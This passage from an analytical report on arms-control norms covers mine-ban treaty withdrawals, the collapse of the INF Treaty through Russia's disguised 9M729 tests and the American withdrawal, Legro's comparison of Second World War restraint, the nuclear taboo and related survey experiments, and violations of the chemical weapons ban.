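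The difference between them is largely a matter of timing. The delay clause makes leaving easy before a war and nearly impossible during one. A state that fears invasion therefore has a reason to leave early, even if it might never need mines. Ukraine had not left by the time it was invaded. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, the clause then made a lawful exit more burdensome than Ukraine would accept, so Ukraine broke the rule instead. But without the delay, any party could free itself within six months of an attack, and the ban would protect few civilians in a long war. Kolb worries that such a strict rule could discourage states from joining humanitarian treaties.

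Tolerating unlawful suspensions carries a different risk. Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law* (2025) argues that governments make commitments partly because they expect others to keep theirs, and may not bother if any state can suspend a treaty without warning. Doubtful legal arguments also make it harder to tell a lawful act from a breach. Both problems are much smaller when a state withdraws with proper notice, because the other parties accepted that possibility when they joined.

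Still, one withdrawal can encourage another. Four of the five mine-ban withdrawals began with a joint recommendation, and Ukraine's spokesman later used all five to defend an unlawful suspension. Lithuania may also be getting used to leaving treaties. It left two treaties banning weapons in 2025, and in October 2026 its parliament gave first-reading approval to an amendment that would lift the constitutional ban on weapons of mass destruction, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania* (2026). The amendment would not release Lithuania from the NPT.

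Fear of Russia explains most of this without contagion. All five states border Russia, and no state elsewhere has followed them out of the Mine Ban Convention. Lebanon joined during a conflict of its own, and Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined as well. An exit clause alone doesn't make states leave either, since governments have been able to withdraw from the NPT since 1970 and only North Korea has claimed to. So lawful exit seems to do limited harm to respect for treaties in general. It does more harm to the particular norm, because the five governments weighed the ban against their security and decided it was not worth keeping.

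Withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty could also be hard to reverse. Greece rejoined the European Convention on Human Rights in 1974, after its military regime fell. The states leaving the mine ban would need to feel safe from Russia before rejoining, and by then Poland and Finland may have millions of new mines and an industry that makes them.

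## How the INF Treaty collapsed

The United States left the INF Treaty lawfully, after giving the required six months' notice. According to American intelligence agencies, Russia had by then been violating it in secret for years. Whether the treaty's collapse was the decay of a norm or the end of a deal depends partly on how far either government had internalized the ban.

### What the treaty removed

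The treaty grew out of a crisis in NATO, the Western military alliance. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most of Western Europe but not the United States. European leaders feared that an American president would not risk his own cities to defend theirs. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in five European countries and to offer the Soviet Union talks on limits. Nearly three million people across Europe protested against the deployment in October 1983. Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both sides give up these missiles entirely, and Gorbachev accepted the idea in 1987.

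The ban covered ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warheads they carried, and their launchers. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Each government inspected the other's listed sites at short notice and kept a permanent watch outside one missile assembly plant in the other country. As the treaty provided, the inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the destruction was complete. The ban had no end date, but after the inspections ended each side had to rely on its own satellites and sensors to check compliance.

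More inspections might not have caught what Russia did next, because inspectors could visit only listed sites and watched only one factory. But the visits had kept officers on both sides in regular contact. The Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for complaints, also stopped meeting after 2000.

In the United States, the norm survived mostly as procedure. The Defense Department reviewed new weapons for compliance, and when it began studying a new ground-launched missile in 2017, it kept the research within the treaty's limits. On 19 August 2019, 17 days after the treaty ended, it announced that it had tested a cruise missile that the treaty would have banned, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis* (2019). American officials obeyed the treaty until it ended and then abandoned its limits, which suggests that they respected it as law but had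 no particular objection to the missiles.

Compliance had also required little sacrifice from the United States. Anderson and Nelson (2019), in *The INF Treaty*, point out that American commanders in Europe in the late 1970s were generally satisfied with the nuclear forces they had, and that the new missiles were meant to reassure allies. The United States spent $10 billion on the missiles, deployed them for about three years and then destroyed them. Its three decades of compliance are therefore weak evidence that it had internalized the norm.

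Russia had given up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and had more reason to want them back, because many of its possible enemies were within their range. Aversion to the missiles was probably strongest in Western Europe, whose governments were not parties to the treaty. People there had marched against the missiles, and governments had nearly lost the argument over hosting them.

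### Russian complaints

By March 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had sounded out his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, about Russia possibly leaving the treaty, according to a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. Russia also suggested that both countries leave together, but the United States declined. In 2007 Ivanov told Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted the banned missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The same year, Putin threatened to leave the treaty so that he could aim missiles at the defences the United States planned to build in Poland and the Czech Republic.

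The complaint about other countries had some basis. Anderson and Nelson cite analyses from around 1990 that found only eight states able to produce missiles with ranges over 300 kilometres largely on their own. In 2014 a Russian deputy defence minister claimed that almost 30 countries had intermediate-range missiles, most of them close to Russia. He was an interested party, and his figure counts countries that had missiles rather than those able to produce them, but missiles had spread to more countries.

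In late 2007 Russia proposed at the United Nations that every country with the kinds of missiles banned by the INF Treaty join the ban, and the United States supported the idea in a joint statement. No other state joined. The United States and the Soviet Union had each given up their missiles to eliminate the other's, but by 2007 neither the United States nor Russia had any left to offer, so China or Pakistan would have disarmed without getting anything in return.

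Russia could then have used the withdrawal clause, as the United States did later, and Ivanov's complaints would have given it a respectable case. But withdrawing would have freed the United States to put missiles back in Europe. By violating the treaty secretly, Russia kept the United States bound by it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Russia may have stayed in to delay an American response while it finished developing and testing its new missile.

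### How Russia hid the missile's range

The missile was the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had probably begun developing it by the mid-2000s. In a common account, which Anderson and Nelson follow, Russia decided to cheat after its United Nations proposal failed. If Coats was right, work on the missile had started before then. Russia might still have decided to break the treaty after the proposal failed, since the same missile would have been legal on a ship.

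The treaty let each side test a naval or air-launched missile from land, at any range, if the launcher was fixed and used only for testing. According to Coats, Russia used this exception to disguise its tests of the 9M729. It first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which looked like a lawful test of a naval missile. It then fired the missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, which looked like a lawful test of a short-range ground missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile that it knew could fly far beyond the 500-kilometre limit. To prove a violation, American analysts had to show that both sets of tests used the same missile.

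Russia began testing the missile in 2008, but the United States did not publicly find it in violation of the treaty until July 2014. The Obama administration told members of Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO in January 2014. Two senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department official who handled the issue, testified that the United States did not know until later in the series of tests that the missile was ground-launched. Her account fits Coats's description of the tests but does not rule out the senators' suspicion.

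Russia also found a lawful way around the limit. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in a test, so a single flight beyond 5,500 kilometres put a missile outside the ban. In May 2012 Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres, reportedly with one warhead. It then tested the missile twice at about 2,050 kilometres, the second time with a new payload that may have held several warheads. When senators asked about this tactic in 1988, the treaty's chief American negotiator confirmed that it would be legal. The State Department later qualified his answer, saying a missile tested with a different payload at the shorter range might count as a new type.

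The shorter flights have a possible innocent explanation, because they ended at the site where Russia tests its missile-defence radars. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile expert, was unconvinced. *The Oreshnik IRBM* (Lewis and Stein, 2024) discusses the RS-26 as a copy of the SS-20 idea, which was to remove the third stage from a long-range missile and add warheads. Lewis thought this a more serious evasion of the treaty than the cruise missile, although it was technically legal. A numerical limit is difficult to reinterpret, but Russia could meet this one by exploiting the rule for measuring range.

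### Four years of talks

When the United States found in 2014 that Russia had violated the treaty, Russia denied that the missile existed. A meeting that September made no progress. Gottemoeller told Congress in December 2015 that exposure was at least keeping Russia from deploying the missile, since deployment would confirm the violation to the world. A year later Russia deployed it. The United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission in November 2016, the first in sixteen years, and another in December 2017. Neither meeting resolved the dispute.

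Shortly before the second meeting, the United States published the missile's Russian name, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged the missile but said it complied with the treaty. It described the 9M729 as an upgrade of an existing short-range missile and said its longest flight, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 kilometres.

That flight proves little, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until its fuel ran out, and a missile can land sooner. The change of story also hurt Russia's credibility, because a government with a compliant missile had no obvious reason to spend three years denying that it had the missile.

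On 20 October 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from it. European leaders, including the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, reportedly persuaded him to wait. On 4 December the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance.

In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to display its 9M729 missile if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The American delegation refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment. The demand had a legal basis, since the treaty banned every missile of a type once one of them had broken the rules, and a static display could not have revealed the missile's range. But by refusing, the United States passed up a chance to examine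 the missile and to answer the Russian complaint that worried people most. Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign officers and reporters, though NATO officials stayed away. Russia said the 9M729 was slightly longer than its predecessor because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system.

The United States suspended the treaty and gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and Russia suspended it the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

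The Soviet Union had earlier reversed a violation of another arms control treaty. In 1983 the United States detected a Soviet radar that broke the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet government insisted it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration stayed in the treaty and kept complaining. The Soviet Union stopped building the radar in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and began dismantling the site in 1990, probably because Gorbachev wanted agreements with the United States more than he wanted the radar. Putin showed no comparable interest in saving the INF Treaty.

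### Russia's counter-charges

Russia answered the American accusation with three of its own. The first concerned the targets that the United States fired to test its missile defences. They were built partly from old long-range missiles, and one flew about 1,000 kilometres. The charge is weak because these targets had never carried warheads. The treaty banned only missiles that a party had tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and it allowed the use of old booster stages for research.

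Russia's complaint that armed drones violated the treaty was stronger than American officials admitted. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and some armed American drones can fly more than 500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a remotely piloted drone may not count as unmanned, but that is hard to accept because Americans usually called drones "unmanned aerial vehicles". A stronger reply is that a drone returns after dropping its weapons, as an aircraft does, whereas a cruise missile destroys itself on the target. The negotiators plainly had weapons that destroy themselves in mind, but they did not write that into the definition.

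Russia's last and strongest charge concerned the American missile-defence site in Romania, which began operating in May 2016. The site used the Mk 41 launcher, which on ships also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the Romanian version lacked the software and equipment to fire them. Under the treaty, a launcher was illegal only if it had fired a ground-launched cruise missile, which no land-based Mk 41 had done, so the launchers were probably legal. But nobody could tell the two versions apart from the outside, and the treaty didn't require a visible difference, though some other arms control agreements had.

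The American test of August 2019 strengthened Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania, because the cruise missile reportedly flew from a Mk 41 launcher on land. The test broke no rule, since the treaty had ended. It showed that the basic hardware could launch such a missile from land, but not that the Romanian launchers could have done so without changes.

Russia's three charges were not comparable to the American one, because each concerned equipment that the United States operated openly and defended under the treaty's text, while Russia had disguised its tests. Russian officials also pressed their charges much harder after the United States found Russia in violation in 2014.

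### Evidence the allies could not see

The United States weakened its case by keeping most of its evidence classified. The 2014 finding did not name the missile or describe the tests. Outside experts had to guess, and suggested a short-range cruise missile, a naval missile fired from the wrong launcher, and the RS-26. In 2017 the State Department listed the kinds of information it had given Russia, such as the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but did not publish the information itself.

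The allies were slow to say that Russia had violated the treaty. At a NATO meeting in October 2018, Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment". On 30 November Coats publicly described the fixed and mobile launches, and four days later the alliance's foreign ministers said outright that the 9M729 violated the treaty. This sequence suggests that even a short public explanation helped, though private briefings and the promise of a 60-day delay may have done as much to persuade the allies.

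The best evidence for the violation came six weeks after Trump had announced that he was leaving the treaty, so many Europeans heard it only after the United States had become the country that was ending the treaty. On the day it lapsed, the Federation of American Scientists' *The INF Treaty Officially Died Today* still said only that Russia "probably" was violating it. Intelligence agencies had a reason to be cautious, because details of the tests could have shown Russia how the Americans tracked them, but this secrecy also protected Russia.

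### After the treaty

Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did so first. *The End of the INF Treaty*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that this promise did not cover the 9M729, the missile that had caused the dispute, because Russia maintained that it was a short-range missile. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that Russia already had 16 launchers with 64 of these missiles.

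American plans took longer. Most Asian allies looked unlikely to accept the missiles, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Eulogy for the INF Treaty*. But in April 2024 the US Army took a launcher that can fire Tomahawks to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. That July the United States and Germany announced that American long-range missiles would begin rotating through Germany in 2026, and France, Germany, Italy and Poland agreed to develop long-range missiles together. All these plans involved conventional weapons.

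In November 2024 Russia hit a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new missile, the Oreshnik, which releases several warheads. Lewis and Stein think it is a version of the RS-26 and that this was the first combat use of an intermediate-range ballistic missile, although it flew less than intermediate range. So Russia probably brought back, under a new name, the missile that had avoided the treaty's limits in 2012, and it used the missile in war while its own moratorium was still in force.

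Russia dropped the moratorium in August 2025. Radio Free Europe's Armenian service noted that the foreign ministry did not say what it would do next, but Putin had announced days earlier that Oreshnik missiles would go to Belarus by the end of the year. They entered service there on 30 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia's nuclear-capable Oreshnik missiles have entered active service, Moscow says* (2025). Belarus expected up to ten systems with a range of about 5,000 kilometres. Russian state media boasted that a missile could reach NATO headquarters in Brussels in 17 minutes. Nobody can tell before impact whether it carries a nuclear warhead. In February 2026, the month New START expired, deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko was still citing the moratorium as proof of Russian restraint, according to Mail.ru's news service.

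New missile limits came up in November 2026 during talks in Abu Dhabi on ending the war in Ukraine. The United States asked Russia to propose a security agreement with Europe, according to an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *U.S. asks Russia to propose new security agreement with Europe* (2026). UNN's *Europe is ready to discuss with Russia the revival of Cold War-era* (2026) reports that European officials told the Financial Times they were open to discussing treaties that limit the deployment of certain missiles. No government had announced a schedule, and according to Fakti's summary of the Financial Times article, it was unclear whether talks on specific limits had begun.

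Under a Russian plan leaked to the German newspaper Bild, Russia would remove its nuclear weapons from Belarus and keep intermediate-range missiles out of the country. In return, NATO would give up its bases in the Baltic states and Finland would leave the alliance. Interfax-Ukraine reports that, according to Bild, several such plans were circulating and nobody knew whether Putin supported this one.

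The offer was weaker than it sounded, because an Oreshnik has a range of 5,000 kilometres and can reach nearly all of Europe from western Russia. Moving the missiles out of Belarus would add only a few minutes to their flight. The negotiators of the 1980s faced the same problem with the SS-20, which the Soviet Union could have moved between Asia and Europe, and they solved it by banning the missiles everywhere. According to Fakti's *Russia wants London and Paris to end Europe's nuclear protection*, the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, also objected that discussing Russia's wishes for European security before a ceasefire would mean walking into a trap.

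### Testing the explanations against the dates

Commentators have offered at least five plausible reasons for the collapse, but the pressures they describe began at very different times.

| Explanation | Early sign | Time before Trump's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty lost its original purpose | Soviet Union dissolves, December 1991 | Nearly 27 years |
| New technology | Dispute over an American target missile, 2001 | About 17 years |
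| Missiles in China and other countries | Ivanov's approach to Rumsfeld, by March 2005 | More than 13 years |
| Russian cheating | First tests in 2008, deployment in December 2016 | 10 years, or 22 months from deployment |
| Politics in Washington | John Bolton becomes national security adviser, April 2018 | Six months |

This comparison favours triggers over slow causes, so the last row is not automatically the best explanation, but the comparison does show what each explanation leaves out. Cheating alone does not explain why the United States left in 2018. The Obama administration had known of the violation for years and stayed, apparently because it did not think the missile changed the military balance. The Trump administration at first took a similar view. In December 2017, a year after the deployment, a senior State Department official called the treaty a "pillar" of international security,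 and the administration adopted a plan of sanctions, talks and research meant to bring Russia back into compliance.

Ten months later Trump abandoned that plan. Bolton had argued since at least 2014 that the United States should treat Russia's breach as an opportunity to leave the treaty. The Congressional Research Service found little evidence that Washington consulted its European allies first. The timing is hard to explain without Bolton, but Republicans in Congress had been pushing the same way for years, and in 2017 Congress ordered work on a new missile in response to Russia's. President Joe Biden extended New START in 2021 but did not revive the INF Treaty. Politics in Washington probably decided the date of the withdrawal, but it is less clear that they caused it.

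China's missiles gave the United States a second justification for leaving the treaty, and the American launcher in the Philippines suggests that it was more than a pretext. But China had been outside the treaty since it was signed in 1987. In March 2017 General Paul Selva, the second most senior American officer, told Congress that the military could meet all its requirements without breaking the ban, using missiles on ships and aircraft. The Chinese threat explains Russia's conduct even less well. The Federation of American Scientists lists four likely bases for the 9M729, and none is near the Chinese border. Selva thought Russia had deployed the missile to threaten NATO.

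New technology made the ban less useful to both sides. In October 2015, Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles more than 1,500 kilometres at targets in Syria. This was lawful because the treaty banned only ground-launched missiles of that range. Anderson and Nelson blame the treaty's rigidity and recommend that future agreements include better ways to review their terms and settle disputes. However, the treaty did let the Special Verification Commission agree on new measures, and the governments did not call a meeting of the commission between 2000 and 2016, so they were partly responsible for the rigidity.

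Anderson and Nelson argue more broadly that the treaty was a product of the late Cold War, which fits Russia best. The American missiles that had frightened Soviet leaders were gone, and Russia faced new missile powers and an expanding NATO. Western Europe still had reason to want the treaty. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said on the day it ended that Europe was losing part of its security.

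### Erosion or a bargain that ran out

Some of the evidence looks like the erosion of a norm. Russia hid the missile and then denied what it could do, as governments do when they break rules that others take seriously. After 2007 its diplomats argued mostly about whether particular weapons complied. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would call that applicatory contestation, which they consider less dangerous to a norm than disputes over its validity.

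But Russia hid its missile tests mainly from the United States, because it wanted the Americans to keep complying with the treaty. In the American torture programme, by contrast, officials hid the facts from colleagues who would have objected on principle. Russia's secrecy is therefore weak evidence of whether its officials thought the missiles were wrong.

The INF Treaty was mostly a bargain, and Russia stopped keeping its side. To say that the treaty "expired" is slightly too kind, because the ban had no end date and Russia could have left openly in 2007, as several governments have since left the mine ban. By staying in and cheating, Russia benefited from American restraint for about a decade after its own interest in the deal had faded. The American withdrawal was more like a normal response to a broken contract than a loss of belief in the ban. The Federation of American Scientists objected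 that withdrawal gave up pressure on Russia and freed it to build more missiles. Its other objection, that nobody should throw away a law because someone has broken it, is weaker because the treaty had no court or police force to hold a violator to it.

The only part of the treaty that resembles an internalized norm is NATO's restraint on land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. In June 2019, weeks before the treaty ended, NATO's defence ministers said they had no intention of deploying new ones, though they had no legal duty to say so and Russia was offering nothing in return. This restraint is narrower than the treaty, which also covered conventional missiles, and Germany agreed in 2024 to host some. It has also required little sacrifice, because US nuclear weapons on submarines and aircraft can reach the same targets.

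## Norms that held under high stakes

This report chose the torture ban and the INF Treaty because they gave way, but failures alone cannot show what makes a rule last. The Second World War allows a better comparison because the same governments entered it with three rules on how to fight, each with a very different level of agreement behind it. The rule they kept was not the one diplomats had worked out best.

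### Three rules in one war

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, compared the rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of chemical weapons. Since the same great powers faced all three in the same war, neither the countries nor the general stakes can explain why the outcomes differed. He rated each rule's standing before the war on three measures:

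- specificity, or how clearly the rule separated what was allowed from what was forbidden;
- durability, or how long it had been in force and how it had survived earlier breaches;
- concordance, or how widely governments accepted it in treaties and diplomacy.

The submarine rule rated highest. Under a 1936 protocol, which Germany accepted, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. The chemical rule was somewhat weaker. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but several parties reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and neither the United States nor Japan had ratified it. The bombing rule hardly existed, since no government had adopted the one a commission of jurists drafted at The Hague in 1923.

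In the Second World War, the strength of a norm did not predict restraint. The norm limiting submarine warfare was stronger than those against bombing and gas, yet a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain declared war. Its captain had broken his orders, but Germany loosened them within weeks. Britain began sinking ships on sight in some waters in the spring of 1940, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Britain and Germany showed restraint in bombing each other for a little longer, although Germany had already bombed Warsaw. Neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe.

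Legro's explanation is organizational culture, a military service's settled beliefs about how to win wars. These beliefs determine what officers plan and train for, and how they interpret the enemy's behaviour. Germany's submarine officers believed in attacking trade and pressed for permission to do it, while Hitler at first wanted to avoid provoking Britain and the neutral countries. The Royal Navy still thought in terms of battleships and had done little to prepare its submarines for a war on merchant shipping, even though it expected Germany to wage one. British airmen believed that bombing an enemy's homeland could decide a war. Most army officers disliked gas because it contaminated ground they wanted to cross and would slow the fast advance they were planning.

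The rule against using gas came closer to failing in Britain than the outcome suggests. In June 1940, with a German invasion apparently near, the head of the British army, Sir John Dill, proposed spraying the landing beaches with mustard gas. One of his officers objected that some officers would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill ordered preparations anyway. In July 1944 he asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on German cities, and they advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. Britain held back partly because of military culture and fear of German gas, but also in large part because the invasion never came.

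Culture is also hard to separate from the norm. An army that expects never to get permission to use gas has little reason to train with it, and after twenty years its officers may regard gas as a nuisance. Legro would count their attitude as culture, though the norm helped to produce it. His ratings also leave out how hard each rule was to follow. A submarine that surfaced to warn an armed merchant ship risked being sunk, and it had no room for survivors. The submarine rule was precise and widely accepted, but following it nearly always meant giving up the weapon's main advantage, while an army that did without gas gave up much less.

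Legro's evidence suggests that a written rule predicts little unless one also knows what the organization that would break it wants to do. He does not conclude that norms are irrelevant.

### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for that lesson, because the armed forces that own them have trained for decades to use them. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that a taboo, a strong inhibition that treats nuclear use as wrong in itself, helped restrain American leaders. She calls the usual explanation for non-use, deterrence through fear of retaliation, "either wrong or incomplete". Her later book expands the argument by comparing the decision to bomb Japan in 1945 with the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf, where the United States had nuclear weapons and did not use them.

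During the Korean War, the United States faced only weak nuclear deterrence. The Soviet Union had first tested a bomb in August 1949, and China, which entered the war in late 1950, had none. In November 1950 President Truman told reporters that using the bomb was under active consideration, and the British prime minister flew to Washington in alarm. American commanders could find few suitable targets and wanted to save a limited stockpile for a possible war in Europe. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) notes that the Eisenhower administration still seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the war. According to the minutes of a meeting in March 1953, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed.

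Their complaint is good evidence that the taboo existed, since they would otherwise have had no reason to plan its destruction, and equally good evidence that neither man had internalized it. In Kutz's terms, they treated the norm as an obstacle, though it had barely formed. The norm held despite their disapproval, probably because allies and the public did not share it.

Vietnam is Tannenwald's best case, because the United States fought for years and lost. In 1966 four scientists who advised the Pentagon studied the use of small nuclear weapons there. They concluded that the weapons would do little against scattered troops in forests, and that American bases would be far better targets if the Soviet Union or China supplied similar weapons to the other side. In early 1968 General William Westmoreland, the American commander, set up a small group to study nuclear options for defending the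 besieged base at Khe Sanh, and Washington told him to stop. In April 1972 President Nixon raised the idea of using nuclear weapons in a conversation recorded on a White House tape, and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, answered that it would be too much.

By the 1991 Gulf War, American officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. Colin Powell, then the senior American officer, had his staff work out what it would take to destroy an Iraqi armoured division in the desert with them. The staff found it would take a considerable number of small ones. Powell wrote in his memoirs that the study left him more convinced that such weapons were impractical, and he had the study destroyed.

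These cases count against deterrence as a complete explanation, and Tannenwald adds two anomalies. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons have also attacked countries with them, as China did American forces in Korea and Argentina did Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Those attackers presumably did not expect a nuclear reply. But they may have expected none because they thought the war mattered too little to their enemy, not because they were counting on a taboo.

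The harder rival to the taboo, as an explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons, is their limited military usefulness. Nearly every time American officials studied using them in detail, they found that the weapons would not work very well. That finding could give cover to officials who wanted to protect the taboo, but officials with no moral objection could also reach it honestly. According to Tannenwald, rationalist scholars such as Thomas Schelling offer an explanation in between. They argue that nuclear weapons are so destructive, and defence against them so hopeless, that a shared convention of never using them is in everyone's interest. A government can keep such a convention just by calculating its own interest, as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road.

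Guided nuclear warheads with a low yield, or explosive power, can destroy a buried bunker with fewer civilian deaths than larger, less accurate ones. If leaders have refrained from nuclear use mainly because the weapons were clumsy, better ones make use more likely, whereas a taboo should rule out a small, accurate bomb as firmly as a large one. Neither prediction has been tested. Russia threatened nuclear use several times after invading Ukraine, and American officials took the danger seriously in the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces were retreating. Russia didn't use the weapons, but the United States had privately warned it of severe consequences, and China and India had objected in public, so both fear and disapproval gave it reason to refrain.

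### What Americans say they would accept

Historical records cannot show what leaders would have done with more useful nuclear weapons, but a survey can vary their usefulness and keep everything else fixed. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave several hundred Americans a news story about an al Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. Each group read different estimates of the attacks' chances of success. When both had a 90% chance, only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional chance dropped to 70%, about two-fifths did, and when it dropped to 45%, slightly more than half did. A taboo should not give way because the alternative is less reliable, and Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and thinks mainly about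 consequences.

The scenario in the next study was closer to the situation in 1945. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a war that Iran had started by attacking an American warship. The president could send troops on to Tehran, losing about 20,000 American lives, or strike the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. The polling company YouGov presented versions of this scenario with different strikes to a representative sample in July 2015. The table combines the results reported in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* and Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017).

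| Strike on Mashhad | Preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 55.6% |
| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | Less than half |

When respondents were asked instead whether they would approve of a strike the president had already chosen, 60% approved even of the one that killed 2 million, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). The extra aversion to a nuclear weapon itself is the gap between the first two rows, only about eleven points. Most of those who favoured a nuclear strike said the Iranian people bore some of the blame for not overthrowing their government.

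Another version of the survey offered a third option, a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power. Support for the nuclear strike then fell to 40.3%, almost level with the 41.1% who chose the deal. Sagan and Valentino found it striking that so many people would kill 100,000 civilians to avoid a mild compromise. But adding one decent alternative had lowered support for the strike by roughly fifteen points, and real crises usually offer more than two options.

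Earlier polls had shown falling support for the atomic bombing of Japan. In November 1945, 53.5% of Americans supported dropping both bombs and another 22.7% wished that Truman had quickly used many more. By 2015 those shares had fallen to 28.5% and 2.9%. The decline could mean that attitudes to nuclear weapons had changed, or only that Americans no longer felt threatened by Japan. The results of the Iran experiment fit the second explanation better.

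Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictitious scenarios lack real political stakes and context. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 election, using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* likewise calls the survey evidence impressive but contested. Later studies have also found significant gaps between the public and the elites who would advise a president. These gaps matter more here because the public does not vote on nuclear use. Officials went ahead with torture although a majority of the public opposed it, whereas they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Sagan and Valentino conclude only that public opinion is unlikely to restrain a president, which leaves open whether something else would.

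### Chemical weapons since 1945

Nobody has broken the nuclear norm since 1945, so we don't know how well it would survive a breach. Governments have broken the norm against chemical weapons many times. In the standard account, *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price traces the stigma to history rather than simply to the cruelty of gas, which killed a much smaller share of those it injured in the First World War than shells and bullets did. That history includes the old association between gas and poison and an 1899 agreement that banned gas projectiles before any army had them. Germany evaded the agreement at Ypres in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders instead. Price argues that the ban still marked gas as a separate category of weapon, so that leaders later noticed when they were about to cross the line. Fear of retaliation cannot explain why they held back from using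 gas but bombed cities, since they could expect retaliation for both.

The norm against chemical weapons protected some people better than others. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China, both against enemies who could not retaliate with gas. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran through much of the 1980s and killed thousands of its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja in March 1988. The UN Security Council's resolutions condemned the use of chemical weapons without naming Iraq, which several Western governments were supporting. The norm was at its weakest after 1945 during this period, and the weak reaction probably encouraged Iraq to continue.

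Governments then made the rule much stronger. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans possession as well as use, and its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles by July 2023. The Syrian government, which had not joined the Convention, used sarin, a nerve agent, on suburbs of Damascus in August 2013 and killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American force and a deal Russia helped arrange, it joined the Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but kept some back. It used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical, on other towns. Researchers at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted more than 300 chemical attacks during the war and attributed nearly all of them to the government.

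Other governments responded to Syria's chemical attacks. The United States launched missiles at Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. When Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN inquiry that had been naming those responsible for the attacks, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to give the OPCW that power instead. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to any member. None of this stopped the Syrian government while it was winning the war, partly with chemical weapons.

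In Ukraine the violations are smaller and more frequent. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and of using tear gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of trenches. Police may use tear gas, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. The OPCW has since confirmed tear gas in samples from the front line, but it has no mandate to say who used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russia's use of these chemicals had become standard practice. Ukraine had by then counted about 9,000 incidents, though it linked only a few deaths directly to the gas, which mostly kills by forcing soldiers into the open. Russia denies all of the accusations and accuses Ukraine of the same thing. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council for the first time since the organization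 began.

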